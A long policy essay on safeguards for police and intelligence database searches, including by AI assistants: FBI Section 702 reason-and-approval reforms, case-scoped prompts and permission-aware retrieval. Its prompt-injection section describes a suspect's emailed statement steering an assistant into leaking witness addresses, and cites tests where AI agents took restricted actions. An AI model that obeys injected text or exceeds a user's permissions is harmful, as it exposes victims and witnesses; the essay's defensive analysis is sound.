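The log from Davidson, North Carolina, shows how such work gets mislabelled. An investigator there entered "Employment Background" as the reason for a plate-reader search. The police chief told EFF that this was a "poor choice of words" and that the search concerned a possible protective-order violation found through a background check. If that account is right, the investigator was doing proper police work but had nowhere to file it, and he entered the source of the lead instead of what he was investigating.

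The usual solution is to accept other kinds of number. Raleigh, North Carolina, takes a case number, a warrant number, the dispatch number of a call for service or another "uniquely identifiable number", according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. The worried caller's report gets a dispatch number within seconds, so a welfare check is covered. A tip can get a number when someone records the tip. But "uniquely identifiable number" is loose enough to weaken the control, because software can't look up a number if the issuing system isn't specified.

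An officer may be able to generate a dispatch number himself, which weakens it as a check. If he radios in a suspicious vehicle, the system creates an incident, and he can then run the plate under it. The software can at least record who created the number and flag any search where the same person created and used it. Refusing these searches would be too harsh, because patrol officers do see suspicious vehicles and many of the searches will be genuine.

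An agency could limit the misuse of tip numbers by making them temporary. A number might support searches for, say, 72 hours, after which the officer must either open a case or record that the tip came to nothing. The exact period matters less than requiring a recorded outcome, because a search made for personal reasons has no natural outcome to record.

### Comparing the names in a prompt with the case

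Police search tools are moving from forms to requests written in ordinary language. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Flock announced a product that lets investigators find records and images by describing what they want. A form has separate boxes for details such as the plate or the name, whereas software that takes a prompt must first pick them out of the text.

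To compare a prompt with its case, the software first extracts anything in the prompt that identifies a person, including names, phone numbers, license plates and addresses. It then fetches the list of people in the case from the records management system, along with their aliases, birth dates and vehicles. Finally, it compares the two and decides what to do about anyone who is in the prompt but not in the case.

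Suppose burglary case 26-04817 lists a victim, Maria Delgado, a witness, Joan Pike, and a suspect, Kevin Marsh. After talking to Pike, the detective asks the assistant for earlier reports on Marsh and on Tyler Boone, "who Pike says was driving the van". The software extracts all three names from the request and finds Marsh and Pike in the file, but not Boone, because nobody had connected him with the burglary until an hour ago. The check therefore reports a mismatch even though the request is proper.

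If the system blocks the search, the detective has to add Boone to the file before he can find out whether Boone belongs there. Boone, who may have done nothing, would then be listed in a burglary case just so the software would permit a search. Detectives would also learn to add names freely, and an officer could add his ex-wife to a file so that he could search for her.

A better response is to ask about the mismatch. The assistant fetches the reports on Marsh at once and asks the detective to explain in a sentence how Boone is connected. The detective types that Pike named Boone in an interview that morning. The assistant then runs the search, and the log marks Boone as a new person in the case. A week later, the software checks the file again. If Boone now appears in the interview notes or the list of suspects, it clears the mark. Otherwise, it sends the entry to a reviewer.

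An officer looking for his ex-wife can type the same sentence about her, but he is then making a specific claim about a named witness, which a supervisor can check by calling Pike. He would also have to forge interview notes to clear the mark. This won't stop someone determined, but it is much harder than picking "theft" from a menu.

The delay matters because investigations produce new names. If detectives followed up fifty honest leads for every search they made for private reasons, a strict refusal would block fifty proper requests for each improper one it stopped.

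The comparison can also approve a search it should block. If the officer's ex-wife has the same name as the burglary victim, Maria Delgado, a check on names alone will allow a search for her. Matching on birth dates or record numbers prevents this, but people rarely put those in a prompt. Accepting different spellings allows the search when a detective types "Kevin Marsch", but it also allows more searches for people unrelated to the case.

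Some prompts identify a person without naming them, such as a request for the owner of the blue Honda outside Pike's house. Before showing the answer, the software should therefore repeat the comparison on the assistant's database query, which will contain a plate, and on the result, which will contain the owner's name. It can then ask for the connection, as it did with Boone.

A search for every white van near the burglary that night is meant to find someone who isn't in the case file yet, so the names it returns won't match the file. The software can instead check the search's place and time against the burglary report, and compare names only when the detective picks out one van and asks who owns it.

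## Asking for a written reason and approval before the search

A case number can show that an investigation exists, and a name check can show that the person searched for belongs to it, but neither shows why the user needs the search. An agency can make the user write down the facts behind the search and have someone else read them before the search runs. The FBI introduced both requirements for Section 702 data in stages, while Justice Department lawyers counted the searches that broke the rules. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) gives the fullest account of the results.

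### From a menu to a lawyer's approval

From about 2016 the lawyers found more and more improper searches, many by FBI staff who had misunderstood the legal standard. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The court noted that the CIA and the NSA required staff to write down why a search for an American was likely to produce foreign intelligence. Reviewers had little to check at the FBI because it did not require this.

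| Date | What FBI staff now had to do | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Give a reason, from a menu or in their own words, before viewing results about an American | No record of why they had searched |
| June and August 2021 | Opt in before a search covered Section 702 data | Accidental searches |
| June 2021 | Get a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches | One bad decision repeated many times |
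| Autumn 2021 | Type the specific facts, with no menu | Ready-made reasons |
| March 2022 | Get the deputy director's or a lawyer's approval for sensitive searches, such as those for politicians, journalists or religious leaders | Improper searches for such people |
| September 2023 | Type the reason before the search ran, and get approval for every batch | Staff who read results without giving a reason |
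| April 2024 | Get approval for every search for an American | Continuing violations |

The FBI's 2019 menu listed common situations, such as the person being the subject of an investigation. In September 2021 the court doubted that choosing one of these amounted to a written statement of facts, and the FBI replaced the menu with a text box. Flock later made the opposite change, from free text to a menu of offences. But lawyers from outside the FBI read the entries in its text box and questioned staff about them, whereas at many police departments apparently nobody was reading the entries in Flock's.

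The FBI originally included Section 702 data in searches by default so that nobody would miss a threat. As a result, some staff broke the rules without knowing they had searched that data.

Batch searches multiplied mistakes because a user could run a long list of names under a single reason. FBI staff used batch searching to look up more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign without specific facts about them. Reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches made between 2019 and 2021 to batches. Since the FBI extended its approval requirement to every batch search in September 2023, reviewers have found only two that failed the legal standard.

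The FBI also had to change when its software asked for a reason. At first the software ran the search and hid the results until the user gave a reason, but reviewers found several cases in which staff had used workarounds to read the contents without giving one. The FBI prevented this by requiring the written reason before the search ran.

In April 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, with an exception for threats to life. The FBI allowed only lawyers to approve these searches. The user fills in a form explaining the search and, once a lawyer has approved it, enters the lawyer's name and the date in the search system.

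### Far fewer failures, and mostly clerical ones

In 2021, about 9.4 percent of the searches that the Justice Department's lawyers reviewed failed the legal standard. The rate fell to 3.1 percent in 2022 and to less than 1 percent in the year beginning 20 April 2024.

In that last year the lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans. They found that 127 broke the FBI's procedures, and 68 of those failed the legal standard. Typing errors accounted for 37 of the 68. A misspelled name counts as a failure because the user has no facts to justify searching for whoever the misspelling identifies. Another 13 lacked a limiter, a setting that confines a search to certain case files or dates. Only 18, about one in 500 of the searches reviewed, failed because the user had too few facts to justify the search.

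Most of the remaining violations involved missing approvals. FBI staff ran 49 searches without a lawyer's approval, 23 of them in the first two months of the new rule. In seven searches related to the media, the user got a lawyer's approval but not the deputy director's, and the lawyer had not sent a reminder.

The typing errors and missing limiters point to a weakness in the FBI's software. A lawyer approves a search on one form, and the user then re-enters it in a separate system. In 12 of the 13 searches without limiters, the lawyer had approved a narrower search than the one the user ran. Witnesses wanted the FBI to build the form into the search system, but the system is too old for that.

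Compliance figures published since then are similar. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put compliance with the procedures at 98.5 percent for April to November 2024, and the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* reported 98.9 percent in March 2026. These rates cover every kind of procedural violation, so they are comparable to the 98.6 percent in the inspector general's review, not to the 99.3 percent of searches that met the legal standard.

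### Sorting out the causes

Nobody can say how much each reform contributed, because the FBI introduced them so close together, along with new training and penalties. But most of the improvement seems to have come two years before lawyers had to approve every search for an American. The FBI's internal audit office found that 82 percent of a sample of searches from the year to March 2021 met the legal standard, compared with 96 percent of a smaller sample from July 2021 to March 2022. Both samples included data collected under other surveillance powers, so they don't measure Section 702 alone.

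The default setting probably caused much of the drop in the failure rate, because it removed accidental searches without making anyone more careful. The written reason probably helped too. The Justice Department's lawyers believe it made FBI staff think through the legal standard before searching, and the department's Office of the Inspector General agrees, though neither could measure the effect.

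Universal approval can explain only a fairly small part of the fall in the failure rate. Most of the fall came before approval was universal, and the rate was already down to 3.1 percent in 2022. Approval may have produced some of the later fall, but the FBI also tightened the written-reason rule and introduced new penalties in 2023.

### Violations the figures can miss

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the department's lawyers to judge individual searches. The lawyers worked mainly from the FBI's logs because they had no access to the search systems. The yearly rates are also based on different sets of searches. The lawyers reviewed only some searches in 2021 and 2022, but since April 2024 they have reviewed every search that the FBI labelled as being for an American.

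The label is the weak point because the user chooses it. If someone marks an American as a foreigner, the software doesn't ask for a reason or an approval, and the search is left out of the full review. One FBI employee did this on purpose to see results without typing a reason. The lawyers sampled 10,667 searches labelled as being for foreigners, across 18 field offices and one headquarters division, and found 64 that were for Americans. The user had no approval for 57 of these. The rate is low, but the lawyers don't check every search with this label, so nobody knows the total. The figures also left out searches through the FBI's filter tool.

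The figures are also of little use for judging private misuse, because most of the failures that reviewers found were honest mistakes by people doing their jobs. An official who wants to follow a former partner can invent a reason, and a lawyer who reads only the form may well believe it. Approval would make large-scale misuse much harder, since Zachary Klein in Texas would have needed about thirty signed forms a day, but it might not have stopped him from running two or three searches with a plausible story.

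### Slow approvals and searches nobody runs

FBI witnesses said that lawyers usually approved ordinary searches promptly. Approval for sensitive searches could take weeks or months. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he read each sensitive request in detail and considered whether the FBI could get the information less intrusively. He said he had turned down several, while another witness remembered "two or three".

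Nobody can check either account, because the FBI keeps no record of the requests it refuses. The inspector general recommended keeping one. The FBI replied that this would take additional resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough. A record of refusals seems well worth keeping, because it is the simplest evidence of whether approvers review requests or just sign them. The need is growing, since sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The increase could mean that FBI staff had more such cases or that approval became easier to get.

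The larger worry is that requiring a written reason and approval may discourage useful searches. The FBI searched for Americans 119,383 times in 2022, 57,094 times in 2023 and 5,518 times in 2024. (These totals leave out repeat searches. According to Just Security, the FBI's older method of counting gave around 200,000 for 2022, so figures from the two methods shouldn't be compared.) The office of the Director of National Intelligence credited the 2024 fall largely to tighter rules, including the written reason, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database*. The totals don't show whether the missing searches were pointless or whether some would have uncovered a threat.

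The fall in batch searches shows how much a control can discourage use. FBI lawyers approved 51 batches of searches between March and May 2022 but none between December 2023 and February 2024. One batch can cover a whole list of victims in a hacking case, so some of the batches that were not run may have been useful. In 2025, 786 individual searches were also for a victim's benefit.

Witnesses described a common complaint among colleagues that the "juice is not worth the squeeze". Users can easily come to feel that way because well under half of searches for Americans return any Section 702 data, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers*. A user may therefore fill in a long form, wait for a lawyer and answer an auditor's questions for a search that returns nothing.

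In 2025 the number of searches rose again, to 7,413. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) and The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* both took the figure from an FBI letter to Congress. FBI leaders and the department's lawyers had been urging staff to run searches they could justify, so some staff may have regained their confidence. But one year's increase is weak evidence of that, and the total is still far below 2023's.

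Controls of this kind don't always seem to put people off. Since June 2023 at least one medium-sized FBI field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches, including those for foreigners. Staff there told the inspector general that the lawyers weren't overburdened and that agents and analysts liked the "top cover", meaning protection if somebody later questioned a search. These are the views of a few people in an office that chose the stricter rule, but an approval on file does give an honest user some protection, and an agency that wants staff to accept the paperwork could point this out.

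Just Security proposes instead that a judge approve the searches. If an application were too weak, the judge would refuse it and the agent would face no other penalty. This could relieve agents' fear of being disciplined for honest mistakes, but it probably wouldn't reduce the paperwork, since a court application is unlikely to be shorter than the FBI's form. Congress was still arguing in November 2026 over whether to require a warrant, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

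### Approving a line of inquiry

An agency could not apply the FBI's rule to every prompt to an AI assistant. The FBI's 9,089 searches come to about 25 a day for the whole bureau, while the Pentagon's GenAI.mil receives roughly 350,000 prompts a day. If only one prompt in a thousand involved a personal record, approvers would have 350 requests a day to review, fourteen times the FBI's load.

A supervisor can instead approve a line of inquiry, which is a question about particular people, using particular records, for a limited time. In the burglary case, the detective wants to know whether Tyler Boone drove the van. He writes that a witness, Joan Pike, named Boone in an interview. His supervisor gives him 14 days to search earlier police reports and plate-reader sightings of Boone's vehicles from the week of the burglary. The detective can then ask where Boone's car was on Tuesday, whether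 it was there the night before, and whether any earlier report mentions a van, without seeking approval each time. If he asks about Boone's girlfriend or sightings from last year, the software requires a new reason.

The FBI's approvals already work a little like this, since each can last up to 180 days. That seems too long for an assistant, which can run many searches in an afternoon. An agency should also have its software apply the approved names, dates and databases to every tool call, so that the detective doesn't have to retype them or remember to add a limiter. At the FBI, typing errors and missing limiters accounted for 50 of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard.

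A broad approval could repeat the FBI's problem with batches, because one reason would again cover many searches. Approving a search of "everyone who knew the suspect" would have the same flaw as the list of campaign donors, because nobody has stated a fact about each person. If the detective is investigating known people, the supervisor should approve the search of each person by name. If the detective is looking for an unknown driver, the approval can specify a place and time instead.

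An analysis on the Cato Institute's website warns of "predicate laundering", in which AI combines searches that each look innocent into a file on one person, and no single overseer sees that file. Approving each search separately would make this worse, because each approver would see only one harmless piece. A supervisor who approves the whole inquiry has a better chance of noticing, provided the software shows what the assistant has collected so far. An agency could require a new review after, say, the twentieth search about the same person.

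An agency should use prior approval sparingly. The FBI had already cut its failure rate to 3.1 percent before lawyers had to approve each search for an American, and a patrol officer at a traffic stop can't wait for approval. A written reason is enough for most record lookups. Approval makes more sense for large sets of searches, searches about people such as journalists and politicians, and inquiries that keep growing.

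It is less clear who should approve these requests. A detective's own supervisor knows the case and can spot a false statement about it, but may want the result as badly as the detective does. A lawyer knows the legal standard but depends on what the form says. The FBI has tried only lawyers as approvers, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General advised it to run a monitored pilot before letting supervisors take over any of the approvals.

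### Asking when the assistant reaches for a record

The 2021 change of default suggests when to ask for the reason. If an assistant starts without access to personal records, the software can wait to ask until a request needs one, such as a criminal history. It then shows the planned search and asks the user to confirm it and explain why it is needed. Users who only want help with a paragraph don't have to give a reason.

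A person has to decide whether to switch on access to criminal records. If the model can do so because the records might improve its answer, users will again search sensitive data without meaning to, as FBI staff did before 2021.

The user must also give the reason before the search, which matters more for an assistant than it did for the FBI's system. In the FBI's original design, the results existed but the user couldn't see them. An assistant adds whatever it retrieves to the model's context, and the model may use it in later answers even if the software never displays the record. The detective could refuse to give a reason and still receive an answer influenced by the hidden record.

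The software can also catch some of the labelling errors that the FBI's approval rule missed. If a search marked as foreign contains an American phone number or address, the software can ask the user to confirm the label. The approval step would then depend less on the user's honesty or memory.

### Letting the assistant write the reason

The FBI's internal audit office has developed a tool like this, the Query Assistant, which it planned to launch in August 2025. The user describes a proposed search, its purpose and the facts behind it. The tool rates the risk of breaking the rules as low, medium or high, explains the rating and links to the guidance. It also compares the proposed search with past searches that the lawyers found improper.

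When the DOJ Office of the Inspector General wrote its review, it was too early to tell whether the Query Assistant worked. Some witnesses expected it to discourage searching even more, because a user who saw "high risk" might drop a proper search instead of fixing the explanation. One doubted that the ratings were accurate. Witnesses were much more enthusiastic about a practice system, where new staff could try searches without touching real data or risking a violation.

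The developers were also considering machine learning to help users write the reason. This is riskier than rating a draft, because users notice a missing fact when they have to write the facts down themselves. In most of the 18 searches that lacked sufficient facts, the user could not connect the search term to a suspect, or the suspect to a foreign power. Suppose an agent finds a phone number in some notes and asks an AI to justify searching for it. The model may write that the number belongs to an associate of the suspect, even if nobody has established this. If the agent approves the sentence because it is convincing, the lawyer who reads it next has less reason to ask questions. The court's objection to the FBI's menu would also apply, since the user is accepting a ready-made reason.

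Letting an AI assistant help draft the request has some merit. A person who has filled in the same form two hundred times may already be pasting text without thinking, and shorter paperwork would discourage fewer legitimate searches. The assistant can safely fill in the case number, dates, search term and limits, where most of the FBI's failures occurred.

The user should still write the sentence connecting the person to the case. The assistant can help by asking what shows that the number belongs to the suspect, or by pointing out that nothing in the file supports the claim. The log should keep the user's sentence separate from anything the software wrote, so that a reviewer can tell who wrote the explanation.

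The FBI's compliance figures can't show whether AI drafting would do harm, because the inspector general's review period ended before the Query Assistant's planned launch. An agency could test this with a small trial in which some staff write their own reasons and others use AI drafts. Reviewers who don't know which reasons were AI-drafted would check every stated fact against the case file. If the AI-drafted reasons contained more unsupported facts, the agency should keep the empty text box.

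## Limiting what the assistant can retrieve

Written reasons and approvals suit searches that users know they are making. An assistant connected to an agency's documents searches them in the background for almost every question, so nobody could approve each search. The agency can instead use permission-aware retrieval, in which the assistant's search returns only what the person asking is allowed to see.

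### How a passage reaches the model

The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* describes the usual steps. Before anyone asks a question, software converts the agency's files to text and splits them into chunks, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. An embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system stores the numbers and the text in an index.

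When a detective asks about a burglary on Elm Street, a language model may first rewrite his question to include context from his earlier ones. The embedding model turns the question into numbers too, and a search program picks the chunks, perhaps 20, whose numbers are closest to the question's. Software may re-rank the chunks. It then adds them to the language model's context with the question, and the model writes an answer.

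None of these steps checks whether the detective may read the chunks. The search could return an interview from an internal-affairs investigation just because a witness mentioned Elm Street. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the gap between relevance and authorisation. They define secure retrieval as returning a document only if it is relevant enough to the question and the access policy permits this user to see it.

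### Four places to check permission

| Where the check happens | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Each unit or role has its own index, and the assistant searches only the user's | Every shared document needs several copies |
| Before the match | The database sets aside chunks the user may not see, then finds the closest among the rest | Every chunk needs a correct permission label |
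| After the match | The database finds the closest chunks in the whole collection, then software discards the forbidden ones | Few or no chunks may be left |
| At the source | Software asks the system that holds the original whether the user may open it now | Each answer takes longer, and fails if the source system is down |

Separate indexes are the easiest to understand, but they become unmanageable when many roles share documents, according to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026). *HONEYBEE* (2025) describes a compromise that copies only some of the shared material. It used 1.4 times the storage of a single shared index with results filtered afterwards, and searches ran up to six times faster. Full separation still seems sensible for a few collections that hardly anyone shares, such as informant files.

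Filtering after the match is easy to add to an existing system, but it can remove every passage the system fetched, even when the user is entitled to read good ones slightly further down the list. Suppose a user may see 10 percent of the documents and the system fetches the 20 closest passages. On average, 2 remain after the filter. If permission is unrelated to relevance, each passage has a 90 percent chance of being removed, so the chance that none remains is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12 percent.

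Fetching 50 passages raises the average to 5, but still leaves fewer than 5 about 43 percent of the time. If a user is allowed to see only 1 percent of the documents, a search that fetches 20 passages returns none 82 percent of the time.

In practice, whether a user is allowed to see a file is rarely independent of whether the file is relevant to their question. A detective who mostly asks about his own cases will get better results than these figures, while someone asking about a subject whose files are mostly restricted will get worse ones.

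Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with a system that fetched five times as many passages as it needed. In a collection of 100 passages, it found all those that belonged in the top five. With 1,000 passages it found 10 percent of them, and with 50,000 it found 0.2 percent. The filter leaked nothing, but the assistant would have been nearly useless. An agency may then be tempted to widen everyone's permissions until the answers improve.

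Filtering before the match avoids this. *TigerVector* (2025) describes a database that filters first, partly because a single search then returns the full number of results. An agency can also check permissions at the source for the few passages about to enter the context. Twenty checks per question is manageable, and they catch permissions that have changed since the system built its index.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

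A simpler approach is to retrieve everything and tell the model what to withhold. The standing instructions might state that the user is a patrol officer and that the assistant must not reveal internal-affairs files. But the restricted text is then already in the context, and keeping it from the user depends entirely on the model following those instructions.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this is unsafe. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Someone can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's context that it follows as an instruction. A suspect could hide a line in an emailed statement telling the assistant to add the witnesses' addresses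 to its summary. An officer could also claim in his prompt to be from internal affairs.

David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he recommends safeguards in ordinary software that constrain what the system can do. Under a similar rule from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, software outside the model should always determine who may see what and enforce those limits, as Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024) reported.

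### Asking models to enforce the rules

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested how well models apply access rules themselves. They took two public collections of questions about databases and gave each database four roles, from full access to very little. A model received a question, the user's identity and the access policy, and had to write a database query if the policy allowed one and refuse otherwise.

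The researchers compared three designs: one model that makes the whole decision, two models, the second of which checks the first one's query against the policy, and a model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of permitted and refused requests. The table shows how often each design wrongly permitted a request on the harder collection.

| Design | Short policies (about 2,700 characters) | Long policies (about 22,700 characters) |
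|---|---|---|
| One model with examples in the prompt | 12.8% | 19.2% |
| Second model as checker | 5.5% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.0% | 40.0% |

These rates conflict with another figure in the same results. The checker reportedly refused 97.4 percent of the requests it should have refused under long policies, which is impossible if it also wrongly permitted a third of all requests, so one of the two figures must be mislabelled or wrong. The general trend is more believable, because the checker's overall score for refusals also fell, from 0.90 to 0.69. A real agency's permissions would probably look more like the long policies, because they would cover hundreds of staff and years of exceptions.

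The checker did not make the permitted answers worse. On the easier collection, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote correct queries 61 percent of the time without the checker and 73 percent with it. The fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, reached 76 percent on that collection but 34 percent on the harder one.

The models in that experiment were small or are now old, so newer ones might do better. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models on office tasks in which an agent had to work out from the organisation's records whether a request was permitted. The pooled safety score was 88 percent. In a follow-up with six models, the agents carried out restricted actions 3.5 percent of the time when the records contained an explicit refusal, and 10.3 percent of the time when the evidence was missing.

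Most of the improper actions in the missing-evidence condition came from four privacy tasks, and the difference was much smaller on the other tasks. Some of those four depended on whether a particular person had consented, and access to many government records depends on that kind of fact. A model may guess when the evidence is missing, whereas ordinary software can refuse every time.

An assistant may also have a low leakage rate because it doesn't know the information requested. *MemArena* (2026) tested assistants that remember their owner's personal information by having other people ask for facts the assistants should have withheld. Of the 4,202 responses that leaked nothing, only 0.7 percent were refusals on policy grounds. In most of the others, the assistant didn't know the answer. An agency that tested such an assistant might credit its privacy controls for the low leakage rate, then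 find more leaks after upgrading its memory.

How a test counts leaks also matters. *Permit* (2026) describes a method of adjusting a model's internal workings so that the user's permission level determines how much its answers reveal about medical records. In an example at the lowest level, the model withheld every detail about the patient. The paper's test counts a leak when the answer contains text matching a forbidden field, so it could miss a paraphrase such as "a woman in her early fifties" for a patient aged 52.

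### Testing filters outside the model

Arceo and Narsing, who work for the software company Red Hat, tested access filters in OGX, an open-source system they say lets several departments share one assistant. They created 300 artificial documents, 100 each for finance, engineering and legal departments. They then ran 300 searches in which a user from one department looked for another's documents.

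The filter reduced the share of these searches that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98 to 100 percent down to zero. It also stopped all 90 prompt injection attempts, 62 to 80 percent of which retrieved another department's data when there was no filter. The wording of an attack made no difference because the database never returned the forbidden text.

The high leakage rate without a filter is unsurprising because the researchers wrote the searches to find forbidden material, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions would expose such material. The zero rate with the filter depends on assumptions the experiment didn't test, including that every document has the correct ownership label and that the login system correctly identifies each user's department. The researchers were evaluating a design they favour, but their explanation of why it resists injection is convincing.

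The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. In a separate test with artificial data, filtering raised the share of relevant passages among the top five from 20 to 43 percent, because other departments' documents no longer crowded out those from the user's own. The filter's location mattered more than its speed, because someone who tampers with an application on the user's computer can skip a check that runs there. The agency should therefore run the check on its own server.

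*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two ways of storing 50,000 documents. The conventional design keeps the search index and the permissions in separate databases. The alternative keeps both in one database, which applies the access rule itself. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of this research, the rule cut leakage between customers from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries.

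The absence of leaks in 1,000 queries is only limited evidence that the single database leaks less, because a system that still leaked at the old rate would have about a 13.5 percent chance of the same result if the queries were independent. The better argument for the single database is that it has no second copy of the permissions to fall out of date. It also answered queries limited to one customer's data 74 percent faster, so this protection did not slow the search.

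The survey found that leaks return when the permission labels are wrong or when software has to infer the rules from text. One type of defence remained vulnerable after researchers randomly corrupted 5 to 10 percent of the labels. A filter meant to recognise questions about confidential projects caught only about 74 percent when users didn't name the project. Police files would be hard to label well because a single report may contain a victim's address, a juvenile's name and a public road closure.

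### An assistant with more access than its user

An assistant needs an account to reach a criminal-history database. If the agency gives it a service account that can read everything, the database checks that account's rights, not those of the person using the assistant. A records clerk could then use the assistant to get a file that she couldn't open in the database herself.

The usual remedy is to pass the user's identity through with every request, so that the database applies that user's permissions. Developers can also write a filter into each of the assistant's tools, but *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) explains that this is fragile because, with 12 tools and 30 restricted tables, there could be 360 places where a developer might forget the filter. Each omission exposes data without causing an error, so nobody would notice. If the database enforces the rule and the assistant's account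 cannot bypass it, the database refuses the request when a developer makes a mistake.

Passing on the user's identity also limits prompt injection, but if the user is a detective who can read most of the department's files, an email from a suspect could still make the assistant misuse that access. David C relays a rule that while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the assistant would summarise the suspect's email without access to criminal records, and regain access for a separate task.

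### Permissions that are out of date or too wide

Many assistants search a copy of the agency's documents. When a supervisor restricts the original, the copy keeps the old permission until the system updates it. Microsoft distinguishes connectors that fetch documents live, with a permission check at that moment, from connectors that copy them into another company's index. Microsoft was describing competitors' products and has an interest in making them look risky, but the distinction applies to any assistant.

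Microsoft's SharePoint, which stores shared files, has a setting that hides a site from Copilot, the company's AI assistant. The consultancy EPC Group warns that this setting can take more than a week to take effect if the site holds over 500,000 items. That is far too long if an agency has just discovered that a folder of witness statements is open to everyone.

Even an up-to-date permission may be wider than anyone intended. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot shows users only data they have permission to view. But staff share files with a group called "everyone except external users", which Microsoft lists among the common causes of oversharing. A folder of disciplinary letters might have been open to the whole department for years without harm because nobody knew where to look. An assistant can retrieve those letters when anyone in the department asks why a colleague changed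 teams.

The assistant has followed the permissions in this case, so the agency has to fix the permissions. Before switching on retrieval, it should remove access for overly broad groups, look for files that no longer follow their folder's restrictions, and ask the owners of sensitive sites to confirm who needs access. Microsoft recommends similar steps. An agency could also test the assistant from an ordinary employee's account by asking it about salaries, complaints and informants.

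Hiding a site from the assistant is quicker than making these repairs, but it shouldn't replace them. *Control 4.7*, a governance guide for Copilot, warns that the settings for restricting search and discovery don't change permissions and that some content can still appear. It also advises customers to check which features are available in Microsoft's clouds for US government and defence users before deploying them.

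### Copies, combinations and gaps

A detective who is entitled to read a sealed juvenile file might ask for a summary and save it in the squad's shared folder. The summary is a new document, so it takes the folder's permissions and loses the original's restrictions. The same problem can occur automatically if the software caches answers, because a second user who asks the same question may receive information that only the first was allowed to see. Arceo and Narsing also warn that in long conversations, material from earlier turns stays in the context after the user has lost access to it.

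The software can reduce these leaks by giving each summary the strictest restrictions of any document behind it. It should reuse an answer only for someone who is allowed to see all the sources, and check permissions again at every turn of the conversation. This requires a record of the passages used in each answer, and reviewers will also want that record in the log. However, one sealed page can restrict a summary of forty ordinary reports. Staff need a way to ask for a version without that page, or they will start copying text out of the system.

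Checking permissions document by document can't prevent harmful combinations, as in Garrett Lee's example of military readiness data. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, concludes that verifying the user's identity before retrieval is therefore no longer enough. In a police force, expense claims, a duty roster and arrest reports could together identify an informant whom no document names. An agency can stop the assistant from using certain collections together in one conversation, but only if somebody has foreseen the harmful combination.

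Restrictions can also make answers wrong. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) contains 72 tasks in which access control works properly but hides part of the evidence. For example, an officer might ask whether anyone has complained about a care home when the only complaint is in a file the assistant can't access. An answer of "no complaints" would be false and possibly dangerous.

Telling the officer that the assistant has left out a restricted file would reveal that the file exists. It is safer to attach the same notice to every search of this kind, stating that the answer covers only records the user may see. People will soon stop reading the notice, so for important decisions the agency also needs someone with wider access to repeat the search.

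### What official guidance adds

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, explains in *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) that a government body can apply access rights to documents the assistant retrieves, but not to data used to train the model. After training, no setting can reserve part of what the model learned for certain users, so ANSSI recommends training a model only on data that its users are allowed to see.

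A police force that follows this advice would keep case files in a retrieval system and out of the training data for a shared assistant. It would also have to be careful about using staff conversations with the assistant for later training, because they may contain the same restricted material.

More recently, ANSSI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security also recommended giving these systems only the access they need, in *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026). The UK's *AI Insights* warns only briefly about secure access and doesn't explain where to enforce permissions.

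### Permission to see a record is not a reason to open it

These controls check whether a user may see a record, not why they want it, so they would not have stopped Nathan Van Buren, the Georgia sergeant who ran a licence plate for money. They would also let a detective whose unit may read every burglary report ask for his ex-wife's new address if she was once a burglary victim.

*AGL-1* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI in large organisations, would have the system also check whether the user may use a document for the requested purpose. Software can't infer that purpose from a job title, but a permission tied to the detective's own cases would at least keep him out of a burglary file he wasn't assigned.

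## Keeping a conversation inside one case

An assistant can apply that limit to a whole conversation through a matter-scoped session, which confines the chat to the files, people and tools of one case ("matter" is the lawyers' word for a case). The detective picks burglary case 26-04817 from a list of his own cases. The software checks in the records management system that the case is open and that he is assigned to it. It then starts a conversation with an empty context and connects the assistant to that case's documents and the few tools the case needs, such as a plate search for vehicles in the file. It stamps every prompt, tool call and answer with the case number. The session ends at a set time, such as the end of his shift, or as soon as someone closes the case or takes him off it. He has to go through the same checks again to continue the next day.

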